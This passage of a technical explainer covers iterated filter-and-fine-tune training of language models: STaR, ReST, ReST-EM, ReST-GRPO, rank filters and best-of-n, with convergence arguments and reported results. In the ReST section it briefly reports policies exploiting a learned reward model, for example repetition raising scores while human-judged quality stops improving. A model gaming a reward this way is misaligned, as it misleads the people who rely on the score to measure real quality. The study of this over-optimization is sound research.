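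The next step is to show that bad actions disappear. Once the values are near their limit, a clearly inferior action has a lower Q than the near-best actions by at least some fixed factor, so its probability relative to theirs shrinks by at least that factor every round. The policy ends up choosing only actions that are best under the limiting values. Those values therefore satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, which requires each state's value to equal the return from its best action. Only the optimal values solve that equation, so the loop cannot converge to a merely local optimum.

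The theorem allows continuous states and actions if they form compact sets, which here means closed and bounded. It also requires discounting, continuous transitions, continuous and strictly positive rewards, and an initial policy that varies continuously and leaves no action out. In practice, the most restrictive assumption is that there is no function approximation, meaning the algorithm knows the values exactly and can represent any policy. With a neural network, Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

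In a task with finitely many states and actions, the remaining error is at most a constant times a shrinking geometric sequence, which is called *R-linear* convergence. For example, with two actions that return 2 and 1, the shortfall from the optimum eventually halves each round. The general bound shrinks more slowly, by a factor of about 0.69 per round. If both actions start out equally likely, the shortfall is about 0.001 after ten rounds.

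Convergence can be much slower with continuous actions. In another example from the same paper, the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a + 1. Starting from a uniform policy, its shortfall is about 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred. Some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one, so no fixed weight ratio separates the best action from the rest.

Štrupl and colleagues demonstrated the update on a grid of four connected rooms, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for any other move. Averaged over 100 random starting policies, the agent's return rose smoothly toward the optimum. The experiment used reliable value estimates and no neural network, so it tests the exact update.

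### When users do the selecting

A loop can maximize reward even if nobody intends it to. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some public datasets collect the chosen pictures, and later models may train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar loop, in which each new model trains only on chosen outputs. Loops that also mix in original data behave differently, and a later section covers them.

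In their model, a user sees K samples from the current policy and picks each with probability proportional to exp(r). With exact fit, the next policy multiplies the probability of y by

w_t(y) = E[ K e^{r(y)} / (e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y_1)} + … + e^{r(y_{K−1})}) ]

where the average is over K − 1 rivals y_i from the current policy. The fraction is the user's chance of picking y, which is below 1, so no output's probability can rise by a factor of K or more in a single round. A small K therefore makes each round milder. As K grows, the weight approaches exp(r) divided by its mean. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds then match penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, bound the difference between finite and infinite K, and their bound shrinks roughly like √(log K / K).

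With K = 2, the first round raises D from 1% to 1.8%, compared with 8.8% in the limit of large K, and D passes 50% after nine rounds instead of three. The loop converges to the same point under this milder choice rule, but more slowly.

The weight depends on the current policy, so the closed formula no longer applies exactly. Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on progress instead. If r* is the highest reward the base model can reach, each round satisfies

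E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + [(K − 1)/K] · Var_t(e^r) / e^{r*}

As in the formula for a fixed weight, the gain depends on the variance. For the four answers with K = 2, the bound guarantees that the mean of e^r rises by at least 0.44 in the first round, and the actual rise is 1.67. The mean cannot exceed e^{r*}, and as long as it stays well below that level, the variance stays above some positive amount and the mean keeps rising. The mean must therefore converge to e^{r*}, and the variance must converge to zero. The chance of scoring above any given threshold also never falls from one round to the next.

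Let π* be the base model restricted to outputs with the top reward r* and rescaled. By the main theorem, KL(π*‖π_t) goes to zero if the base model gives these outputs positive total probability. The weight depends on y only through its reward, so all the top-reward outputs get the same weight in every round and keep their relative proportions. KL(π*‖π_t) therefore equals −ln of the probability that π_t produces a top-reward output, and the proof shows that this probability approaches 1.

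The positive-probability condition matters for continuous outputs such as images. If a single point has the highest reward, the base model generates exactly that point with probability zero, and the policy concentrates ever more tightly around it without converging in KL divergence. Ferbach and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with eight clusters of points by giving the same top reward to every point within a fixed distance of the target.

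They also ran ten rounds of the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on the 2,500 that survived the comparisons. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes crowded out the other nine classes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

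*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies two selectors who take turns. A model's owner selects training data, and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. If the two share some top outputs, probability concentrates on those and falls exponentially fast for all others. This fits the formula for changing weights, because taking turns multiplies the two selectors' weights, and an output that is best for both has the largest product.

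*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* instead mixes the selectors within a round, so that each choice uses one reward with probability q and a second reward otherwise. About a fraction q of the training data then consists of outputs that do well on the first reward, however rare they were before, so neither group can eliminate the other. If each reward scores its preferred group 3 units above the other group and q is 0.7, the first group's share ends up between roughly 68% and 74%. The result assumes that no compromise output scores well enough on both rewards to gain probability. Outputs that do well on neither reward still lose probability.

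### What is left of the base model

With one fixed reward, the loop can't expand the base model's *support*, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. It therefore converges to the highest-reward output that the base model can produce, which may not be the highest-reward output possible. In theory this rules out little, since language models give almost every text some probability, but real batches miss rare answers.

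The loop also keeps the base model's proportions among outputs that tie for the highest weight. Suppose D has two wordings with the same reward, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2%. After any number of rounds the first is still four times as likely as the second, and in the limit their probabilities are 80% and 20%. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that penalized reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also keeps these proportions. Lowering β makes correct answers more common overall, but it doesn't change the ratio of rare correct answers to common ones. To fix this, they increase the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives.

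In tasks with several steps, this rule applies to complete outputs, not single actions. Suppose the first action is either L, which always leads to a reward of 2, or R, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 1. The base policy makes both choices at even odds, so L starts at 50% and the two outputs that begin with R start at 25% each. The output with a reward of 1 disappears and the other two keep their ratio, so L ends at two-thirds and R at one-third. By then R also always leads to a reward of 2, but it has lost probability because the base policy chose the lower reward after it half the time. A language model's first few words can lose probability for the same reason, even if they are a good way to start.

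Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores, and the output with the higher reward eventually dominates however small the difference, but this can take many rounds. If one output has a reward of 4 and another 3.99, and they start out equally likely, weighting by reward takes about 1,840 rounds to make the first a hundred times as likely as the second. Over any realistic number of rounds, the relative probabilities the base model gives to nearly tied outputs barely change.

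The base model's preferences between outputs with clearly different rewards do not last. The base model makes A sixty times as likely as D, but when the update weights outputs by reward, D becomes more likely than A in the third round and is about 18 billion times as likely by the twentieth.

The limit's distance from the base model therefore depends on how often the base model already produces top-reward outputs. If these outputs have total probability P under the base model, the KL divergence between the limit and the base model is ln(1/P). This gives the 4.61 nats for D. If half of the base model's answers tied for the top reward, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats, however long the loop ran.

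## STaR, ReST and ReST-EM: the algorithms and their results

In practice, each round works from a limited number of samples rather than reweighting every possible output, so the trainer has to decide how to draw the samples, how to score them and what else to put in the training set. STaR (2022), ReST (2023) and ReST-EM (2023) applied this loop to language models and made these decisions differently.

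| | STaR | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions with known answers | Translation | Mathematics and code |
| E-step: samples per prompt | 1, plus 1 with a hint if it fails | 25 to 1,000 | 32 or 64 |
| E-step: filter | Final answer is correct | Learned reward is above a threshold | Answer is correct, at most 10 kept per problem |
| M-step: other training data | None | Human translations that pass the filter | None |
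| M-step: starting model | Original model | Latest model | Original model |

### STaR: filling in missing reasoning

Many datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning to connect them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing reasoning, or *rationale*, and trained it on the rationales that worked. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. A round has four steps:

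1. The trainer shows the current model about ten worked examples followed by a new question, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The trainer keeps the rationale if the answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer reveals the correct answer as a hint and asks for another rationale. If this one ends in the correct answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
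4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the result starts the next round.

In EM terms, the rationale is the missing data. The exact E-step would weight every rationale that leads to the correct answer in proportion to how often the model writes it. If two rationales lead to the correct answer, and the model writes one 20% of the time and the other 10%, their weights would be two-thirds and one-third. STaR uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces only one rationale per question. If that rationale leads to a wrong answer, the question adds nothing to the training set, even though random sampling would reach the correct answer 30% of the time in this example.

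If each question were a separate problem and the fit were exact, this loop would stop after one round unless it used hints, because the solved questions would stay solved and the others would never enter the training set. Later rounds help only because training on solved questions also changes the model's answers to unsolved ones. STaR's experiment on adding two numbers shows this happening in stages. Without hints, the model usually did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round of fine-tuning. After 16 rounds of STaR, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working.

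Rationalization changes the E-step because it samples rationales from the model's distribution given the hint, rather than from its unhinted distribution restricted to correct answers. A trainer could correct for this by weighting each hinted rationale by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. STaR gives them all a weight of 1, so the M-step can teach the model reasoning it would almost never have written by itself. The reweighting formula cannot do this because it only multiplies probabilities the model already assigns.

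The other experiments used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no rationales | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted with examples and rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
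| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was thirty times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. STaR's result is slightly optimistic because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it leveled off and reported the best result on the development set. Without rationalization, keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60.9% to 68.8%, twice the gain from rationalization itself. On GSM8K, hints produced usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference.

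STaR also seems to have improved reasoning that already passed the filter. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher. A correctness filter gives both rationales the same weight, so this improvement must have come from what the model learned on other questions or from which rationales greedy decoding selected.

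The loop needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, it failed to start even on arithmetic. Sampling at a higher temperature to find more correct answers consistently led to worse models than greedy decoding, because more of the correct answers came with wrong reasoning.

### ReST: a learned reward for translation

A sentence has no single correct translation to check against. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a reward model, Metric X, which scores a translation from only the source sentence and the proposed translation. The algorithm has two nested loops. In the *Grow* step, the latest policy generates many translations of each source sentence, and the trainer adds them to the original human translations. In the *Improve* step, the trainer discards everything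 below a reward threshold and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Several Improve steps reuse the same batch with rising thresholds before the policy generates a new one, because filtering translations again takes less compute than generating them.

Sampling, scoring and filtering make up the E-step, and each fine-tune is an M-step. Let λ be the share of the batch that the model wrote, and p(x, y) the distribution of source sentences and human translations. An Improve step with threshold τ then fits the policy to

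q(x, y) ∝ [(1 − λ) p(x, y) + λ π_t(x, y)] · 1[r(x, y) > τ]

where the last factor is 1 if the reward exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The target depends on the batch and the current threshold, but not on the previous Improve step. With exact fit, only the highest threshold would matter, and the earlier steps could be skipped. Gulcehre and colleagues use them because a strict filter leaves little data, on which a language model quickly overfits. Each Improve step therefore continues from the last one at a lower learning rate.

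On a German-to-English benchmark, the supervised starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on a batch of 16 million translations without filtering raised this to 71.9, while four Improve steps on the same batch raised it to 77.8. Most of the gain therefore came from filtering rather than from the extra text. A second Grow step, followed by three Improve steps, raised the reward to 83.1. On an in-house English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

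Gulcehre and colleagues also trained a model with PPO, a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm, on about as much data as one Grow step provides. Its reward was only 71.6, which is 0.7 points above supervised training. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. This suggests that PPO had begun to exploit the reward model. But the gain in reward is very small for online reinforcement learning, so PPO may also have been poorly set up.

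Human raters then scored translations from each version of ReST and from the supervised model on a scale of 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but ranked the versions differently from the reward model. The reward kept rising with more Grow steps, whereas human scores were highest after one. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. In their tests, repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's reward regardless of the translation's quality.

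As in the first section, the proxy keeps improving after true quality has stopped improving, this time across rounds. By that stage, the reward score is weak evidence of quality. For example, the best of 200 samples from a ReST model reached the maximum possible reward and outscored the human reference translations, but the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training data. One plausible remedy is a training loss with a KL penalty. A version of ReST that used one earned high human scores, although ordinary fine-tuning scored better on the reward. Another plausible remedy, which Gulcehre and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to collect new human ratings between Grow steps and retrain the reward model on them.

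### ReST-EM: many samples and a correctness check

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems that a program can check. The reward is 1 or 0, so every threshold between them keeps the same solutions and there is no reason to repeat the Improve step. They also left human-written solutions out of the training data. They restarted each fine-tune from the original model, which mainly helped on tasks outside the training set. The M-step continues until the reward on a validation set stops improving.

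The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets: MATH, with 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 programming problems. Each round drew 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem.

The limit of ten examples per problem changes what the loop maximizes. Without it, a problem's influence is proportional to the model's accuracy on it. With 32 samples, any problem the model solves more than about 31% of the time usually supplies all ten examples, so these problems count about equally. Below that level, influence still falls with accuracy, and a problem with 1% accuracy supplies an example in only about one round in four. The limit therefore moves the loop part of the way toward the normalized objective, which gives each problem equal weight, but it can't help with problems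 the model almost never solves.

The larger PaLM 2 model gained slightly more than the smaller one. Its accuracy rose by 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, compared with 5.94 and 5.6 for the smaller model. Both models also did better than when they were fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Part of the reason is that the model can write several solutions to each problem, whereas the datasets usually contain one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues trained on a single solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems. Model-written solutions still worked better than human-written ones, possibly because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

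Additional rounds helped on MATH but not on APPS. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily in every round on both datasets. On the MATH test set, most of the improvement came in the first round, with smaller gains afterwards. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, as did accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH. This differs from reward hacking because the model did get better at the problems it trained on, though the improvement didn't carry over to new ones. The theory of the exact loop doesn't address this failure, since it covers only the training prompts.

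More rounds also mean more samples, so the gain on MATH could come from the extra data alone. To check, Singh and colleagues ran one round with three times as many solutions per problem. It reached 40.3%, while the ordinary loop reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Sampling from an improved model therefore seems to have added about 1.6 points. Chance may explain some of this small difference. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, and Singh and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs. If training fit the filtered distribution exactly, repeating a right-or-wrong filter would also bring no gain. A later section explains why real training can differ.

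The loop did not seem to narrow the model's answers much. On MATH, the fine-tuned model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, although the gap was usually largest at k = 1. A majority vote over 64 answers was correct 48.82% of the time for the fine-tuned model and 44.02% for the base model. Both results would be unlikely if training had mostly taught the model to repeat a few solutions it already preferred. The gains were largest on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

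Several other methods have the same structure. RAFT, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Gulcehre and colleagues treat it as ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a filter at a fixed quantile. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Yuan and colleagues studied on GSM8K in 2023, is a single round of ReST-EM. Expert iteration, from 2017, uses search in the E-step to find better outputs than the policy would produce alone, then trains the policy to imitate them.

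### Hints compared with repeated attempts

STaR and ReST-EM have different ways of getting a correct rationale for a hard question, since one gives the model a hint and the other lets it try many times. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, compared these approaches within a single EM procedure. They kept the M-step the same and changed only the sampler:

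- *Rejection sampling* draws rationales until one leads to the correct answer or the model has used up a fixed number of attempts.
- The *STaR sampler* makes one attempt without a hint and, if it fails, one with a hint.
- *Prompt posterior sampling*, or PPS, gives the hint every time. The trainer still discards the rationale if it ends in a wrong answer.

Rejection sampling is the most faithful to EM. With unlimited attempts, it draws from exactly the distribution that the E-step requires, and a limit on attempts only makes it skip some questions. Hinted sampling rarely skips a question but draws from a different distribution. Lee and colleagues derive a bound that shows what this costs. For any sampler q, they rewrite the expected reward as an average over q and apply the inequality z ≥ 1 + ln z, which gives

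E_π[r] = E_q[r · π/q] ≥ E_q[r ln π] + C

where C does not depend on the new policy π. Fine-tuning on the kept samples raises the right-hand side. If q is the current policy, the two sides are equal when fine-tuning starts, so raising the bound also raises the expected reward, as in ordinary EM. A hint makes q different from the policy and leaves a gap between the two sides, and accuracy can then fall while the bound rises.

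Nevertheless, PPS gave the best results. Lee and colleagues first tested two models with about 3 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using 2,000 training questions from each and five rounds. Accuracy rose with every sampler and then leveled off, reaching its highest level with PPS. The STaR sampler always kept more training examples, so PPS's advantage probably came from the rationales themselves. The rationales from PPS were also generally shorter. In one example, the model considered the four options one at a time before training and picked the wrong one, but after training it first explained the process in the question and then chose correctly.

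A January 2026 revision of the paper adds a task in which the model grades answers written by other models. The model scores each answer from 0 to 4 on a quality such as coherence, and Lee and colleagues count how often its score matches the one in the dataset. The table shows the highest test accuracy that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached with each sampler.

| Accuracy (%) | Base | Rejection, 1 attempt | Rejection, 5 attempts | STaR sampler | PPS |
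|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30.4 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Correctness | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Coherence | 36.8 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 15.9 | 22.7 | 40.4 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Verbosity | 23.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

The largest differences are between the samplers that use hints and those that don't. On coherence and correctness, rejection sampling barely improved the base model or made it worse, probably because keeping only correct guesses also changes the mix of scores in the training set. If a model gives most answers a 3, most of its correct guesses will be on answers whose true score is 3, and training on them reinforces this bias. With hints, the training set contains the full range of scores. Part of the advantage of PPS may therefore come from learning how common each score is rather than from better reasoning.

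The difference between PPS and the STaR sampler is much smaller, at most 4.8 points and almost zero on verbosity. These are peak test accuracies, which tend to overstate the accuracy someone would get by choosing a training round without looking at the test set. The results are good evidence that covering hard questions can matter more than an accurate E-step, at least for small models and questions with a few possible answers. They are weaker evidence for dropping unhinted attempts altogether.

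### ReST-RL: using the filter to choose starting points

Online reinforcement learning has a similar problem with hard questions. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, use a ReST-style filter to find better prompts for it. Each round of their training method, ReST-GRPO, works as follows:

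1. The current policy writes several programs for each coding problem, and each program's reward is mainly the fraction of tests it passes.
2. The trainer drops problems on which the rewards hardly vary.
3. If the best program for a problem scores well enough, the trainer cuts it off after various lines and adds the resulting fragments as new prompts.
4. GRPO trains the policy on the original prompts and the fragments, with the policy writing new endings each time.

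The trainer chooses a fragment of j lines with probability proportional to α^(j−1), where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a one-line fragment is twice as likely as a two-line one. This favors short fragments, which leave most of the program for the policy to write.

ReST-GRPO borrows from ReST but no longer follows the EM loop. ReST-EM trains the model on the kept solutions, while ReST-GRPO uses them only as starting points and does all its learning through GRPO on new samples. The reweighting formula therefore does not describe a round of ReST-GRPO.

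Zhoubian and colleagues add a second stage after training. A *value model* learns to predict the final reward of an unfinished program, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose which partial programs to continue and which finished program to submit. They compare the complete system with GRPO and with ReST-DPO, a version of ReST-EM that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average scores on six sets of coding results after two training rounds.

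| Average score (%) | Base | ReST-DPO | GRPO | ReST-GRPO | ReST-GRPO with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 58.3 |

The second round of ReST-DPO barely improved any of the four models. But the comparison is not a fair test of the older loop. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may suit some better than others, and GRPO and ReST-GRPO had extra reward terms to stabilize training. The method in the last column also uses much more compute per answer, since its search considers up to 100 candidates.

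A shorter experiment on Qwen3-8B measures the effect of each part of ReST-GRPO. On a sample of 500 APPS problems, plain GRPO scored 18.0%. Removing the uninformative problems raised this to 19.3%, adding fragments without removing any problems raised it to 19.0%, and doing both raised it to 20.7%. In a longer run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the extra sampling before each round saved more time than it took. ReST-GRPO needed 71 hours to improve the average score by 9%, and GRPO needed 207 hours.

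### The loop beside online reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning is now online. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the prevailing approach, but gives practical reasons to train on a fixed set of samples instead. Online training has to coordinate generation with updates across many machines, and testing a new learning rate means generating all the answers again. A fixed set of answers can be reused for each test.

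The drawback is that the samples soon stop matching what the model would write. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured how much this matters on a synthetic task that asks for counts, sums or medians of filtered lists of integers. Chaudhry gave GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning the same prompts and correctness check. The study tried nine configurations of the fine-tuning method on each of three prompt sets but used one existing recipe for GRPO, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the result. The main comparison used 73 problems that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

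| Training | Times the samples were refreshed | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning, one round | 0 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, three rounds | 2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 299 | 77.8 |

In Chaudhry's experiment, three rounds of training drew 14,016 samples in total, the same as one round, so their advantage of 3.2 points came mostly from sampling a newer model. Singh and colleagues found a smaller gain on MATH, which agrees with this result. Chaudhry's figures are averages over three runs. Repeating the rounds closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's much more frequent sampling or from its use of wrong answers, which the fine-tuning method discards, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

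GRPO's largest gains were on hard problems. On hard test problems, GRPO on the 73 selected problems reached 52.7%, while the fine-tuned models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, about the same as or below the base model's 29.0%. The makeup of the fine-tuning data helps explain the gap. In a set of 100 prompts, 34 were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that the filter kept. The unnormalized objective predicts this tilt toward easy prompts.

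When Chaudhry sampled the model's answers at random, one round of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, though accuracy with greedy decoding barely changed. Much of this gain may come from formatting, since GRPO training that rewarded the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy even more, to 60.3%.

GRPO made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve more kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mathematics. Its method draws samples from the base model and trains on the contrast between better and worse ones, but only at points where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The method matched or beat full reinforcement learning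 on mathematics benchmarks with far less compute, which suggests that constant resampling may not be essential. If this holds more widely, part of the weakness of the ReST-EM loop comes from ignoring failures rather than from working offline.

Loops of this kind remain useful for preparing a model for online training. *Better, Faster* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on reasoning texts first, known as a cold start, can make later reinforcement learning more efficient and improve the final result. The filtering round in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, described in the first section, comes between two stages of reinforcement learning, and the second stage starts from the retrained model. Besides checking for correct answers, the filter uses a second model to reject reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image, and the trainer favors questions on which the kept solutions agree.

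## Fixed thresholds and rank-based filters

In the four-answer example, a fixed threshold could keep every answer with a reward of at least 3, and a rank-based filter could keep the best-scoring 10% of the model's answers. Both do the same thing in the first round, because C and D together hold exactly 10% of the base probability. Either filter leaves C with 90% and D with 10%, for a mean reward of 3.1. In the second round, every answer the model writes has a reward of at least 3, so the fixed threshold changes nothing. The rank-based filter again keeps the top 10%, which is now all D.

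### Why a fixed filter stops

A filter's weight w is 0 or 1, so w^t = w in the formula for t exact rounds. The first round therefore produces the base model conditioned on passing the filter, and later rounds don't change it. Each passing output y has probability π_0(y)/P, where P is the base model's chance of passing, and every other output has probability zero.

With a threshold of 3, P is 0.1. No output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/P = 10, and the policy stays ln(1/P) = 2.30 nats from the base model no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

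Training with several fixed filters in turn produces the base model conditioned on passing all of them, and the order of the filters doesn't matter. If the filters are thresholds on the same reward, only the highest one affects the result.

In practice, a model trained with a fixed filter keeps changing after the first round, for reasons the next section covers, and it can get worse. In *Better, Faster*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for five rounds with STaR or ReST-EM first improved on medical questions and then declined.

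### Why a rank-based filter keeps tightening

The base model's outputs can be laid out on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from best score to worst, with each output taking up a length equal to its probability. A filter that keeps the top fraction q removes everything beyond the point q. An exact fit then stretches what is left to fill the whole line, so the next round's cutoff falls at q² on the original line. Keeping the top fraction q for t rounds is therefore the same as keeping the top fraction q^t of the base model's outputs once.

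The table shows this for a filter that keeps the top half, splitting an answer when the boundary falls inside it.

| Rounds | Share of base model left | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2.44 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 2.88 | 1.58 |
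| 4 | 6.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.16 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 3.64 | 3.16 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.61 |

If the outputs with the top reward have total probability P under the base model, only they remain once q^t is at most P, which takes ln(1/P)/ln(1/q) rounds, rounded up. If P is one in a million, this takes 20 rounds with q = 0.5 and six with q = 0.1.

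The size of the score differences doesn't affect a rank-based filter. If D scored 3.001 instead of 4, it would still take over in the seventh round. If only two equally likely outputs were left, scoring 4 and 3.99, a filter that keeps the top half would remove the worse one in a single round. Reward weighting would take about 1,840 rounds just to make it rare.

The selection compounds because each round ranks the latest model's outputs against one another, so the score needed to pass rises as the model improves. If the trainer instead ranks only the base model's outputs and uses the cutoff for their top tenth in every round, the filter is a fixed threshold and the loop stops after one round.

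When the threshold moves with the model, the effect of filtering compounds across rounds, even without ranking. Gulcehre and colleagues set ReST's first threshold above the current policy's mean reward, so that training on the answers that pass is sure to raise the mean. Suppose a trainer sets the threshold this way in every round on the four answers. The mean starts at 1.51, so the first round removes A. The mean then rises to 2.28, and the second round removes B. It then reaches 3.1, and the third round removes C.

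The q^t result assumes that an output gets the same score every time. If scores are partly random, some outputs pass the filter by chance, and fine-tuning on them cannot carry the random part of their scores over to the next model. If scores were entirely random, keeping the top half would never change the policy, no matter how many rounds were run.

### Best-of-n and tournaments

Many trainers draw n answers to a prompt and keep the best one. Let F(r) be the probability that a base-model answer scores r or less. The best of n answers scores r or less only if all n do, which has probability F(r)^n. Each further round raises this probability to the power n again, so after t rounds it is F(r)^(n^t). Two rounds of best-of-8 therefore give the same policy as one round of best-of-64.

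With n = 2, D rises from 1% to 2.0%, 3.9% and 7.7% in the first three rounds and reaches 72% in the seventh. This is a little slower than keeping the top half, because both draws in a pair are sometimes D and the filter keeps only one of them.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on the n^t result and shows that best-of-n is the optimal policy for a KL-penalized objective. Apart from a correction for repeated draws, the reward in that objective is ln F, the log of the share of base-model answers that score no higher, and the penalty strength β is 1/(n − 1). After t rounds, β is 1/(n^t − 1). With n = 2, β is 1 after the first round and 1/1,023 after the tenth. With a fixed weight, ten rounds would lower β only from 1 to 1/10 (see the section on repeating the exact update). The penalty shrinks exponentially under ranking because each round compares answers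 with those of the already improved model.

Sessa and colleagues compared a fixed reference model with a moving one in an experiment on summarizing news articles. Some runs trained the model to match best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original model. Reward in these runs leveled off, sooner for smaller n. Other runs used best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a reference model that they replaced with the current model every 1,000 steps, and reward in these runs kept rising. Both kinds of run gained about the same reward for a given KL divergence, so the moving reference mainly let runs with smaller n reach higher values of both. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also notes that one round of training on best-of-n makes a model only as good as best-of-n of the original, and that improving further takes repeated rounds.

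Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose the final n in advance, but they warn that a very large n eventually over-optimizes the reward. Repeated rounds of best-of-2 reach a large n quickly, with ten rounds equivalent to best-of-1,024.

*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) softens the rank cutoff by drawing small batches of C stored outputs and keeping the best K in each. With C = 2 and K = 1, this is the tournament selection long familiar from genetic algorithms. An output's chance of selection falls smoothly with its rank, so keeping the best 3 of 6 will sometimes include an output from the lower half of the store. The best output is kept in every batch that contains it, so fitting the selected outputs exactly would multiply its probability by C/K in one round. For the best 3 of 6 the factor is 2, the same as for a sharp cut at the top half. The softer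 cut therefore changes how often middling outputs are selected, but the probability of rare outputs at the very top grows just as fast.

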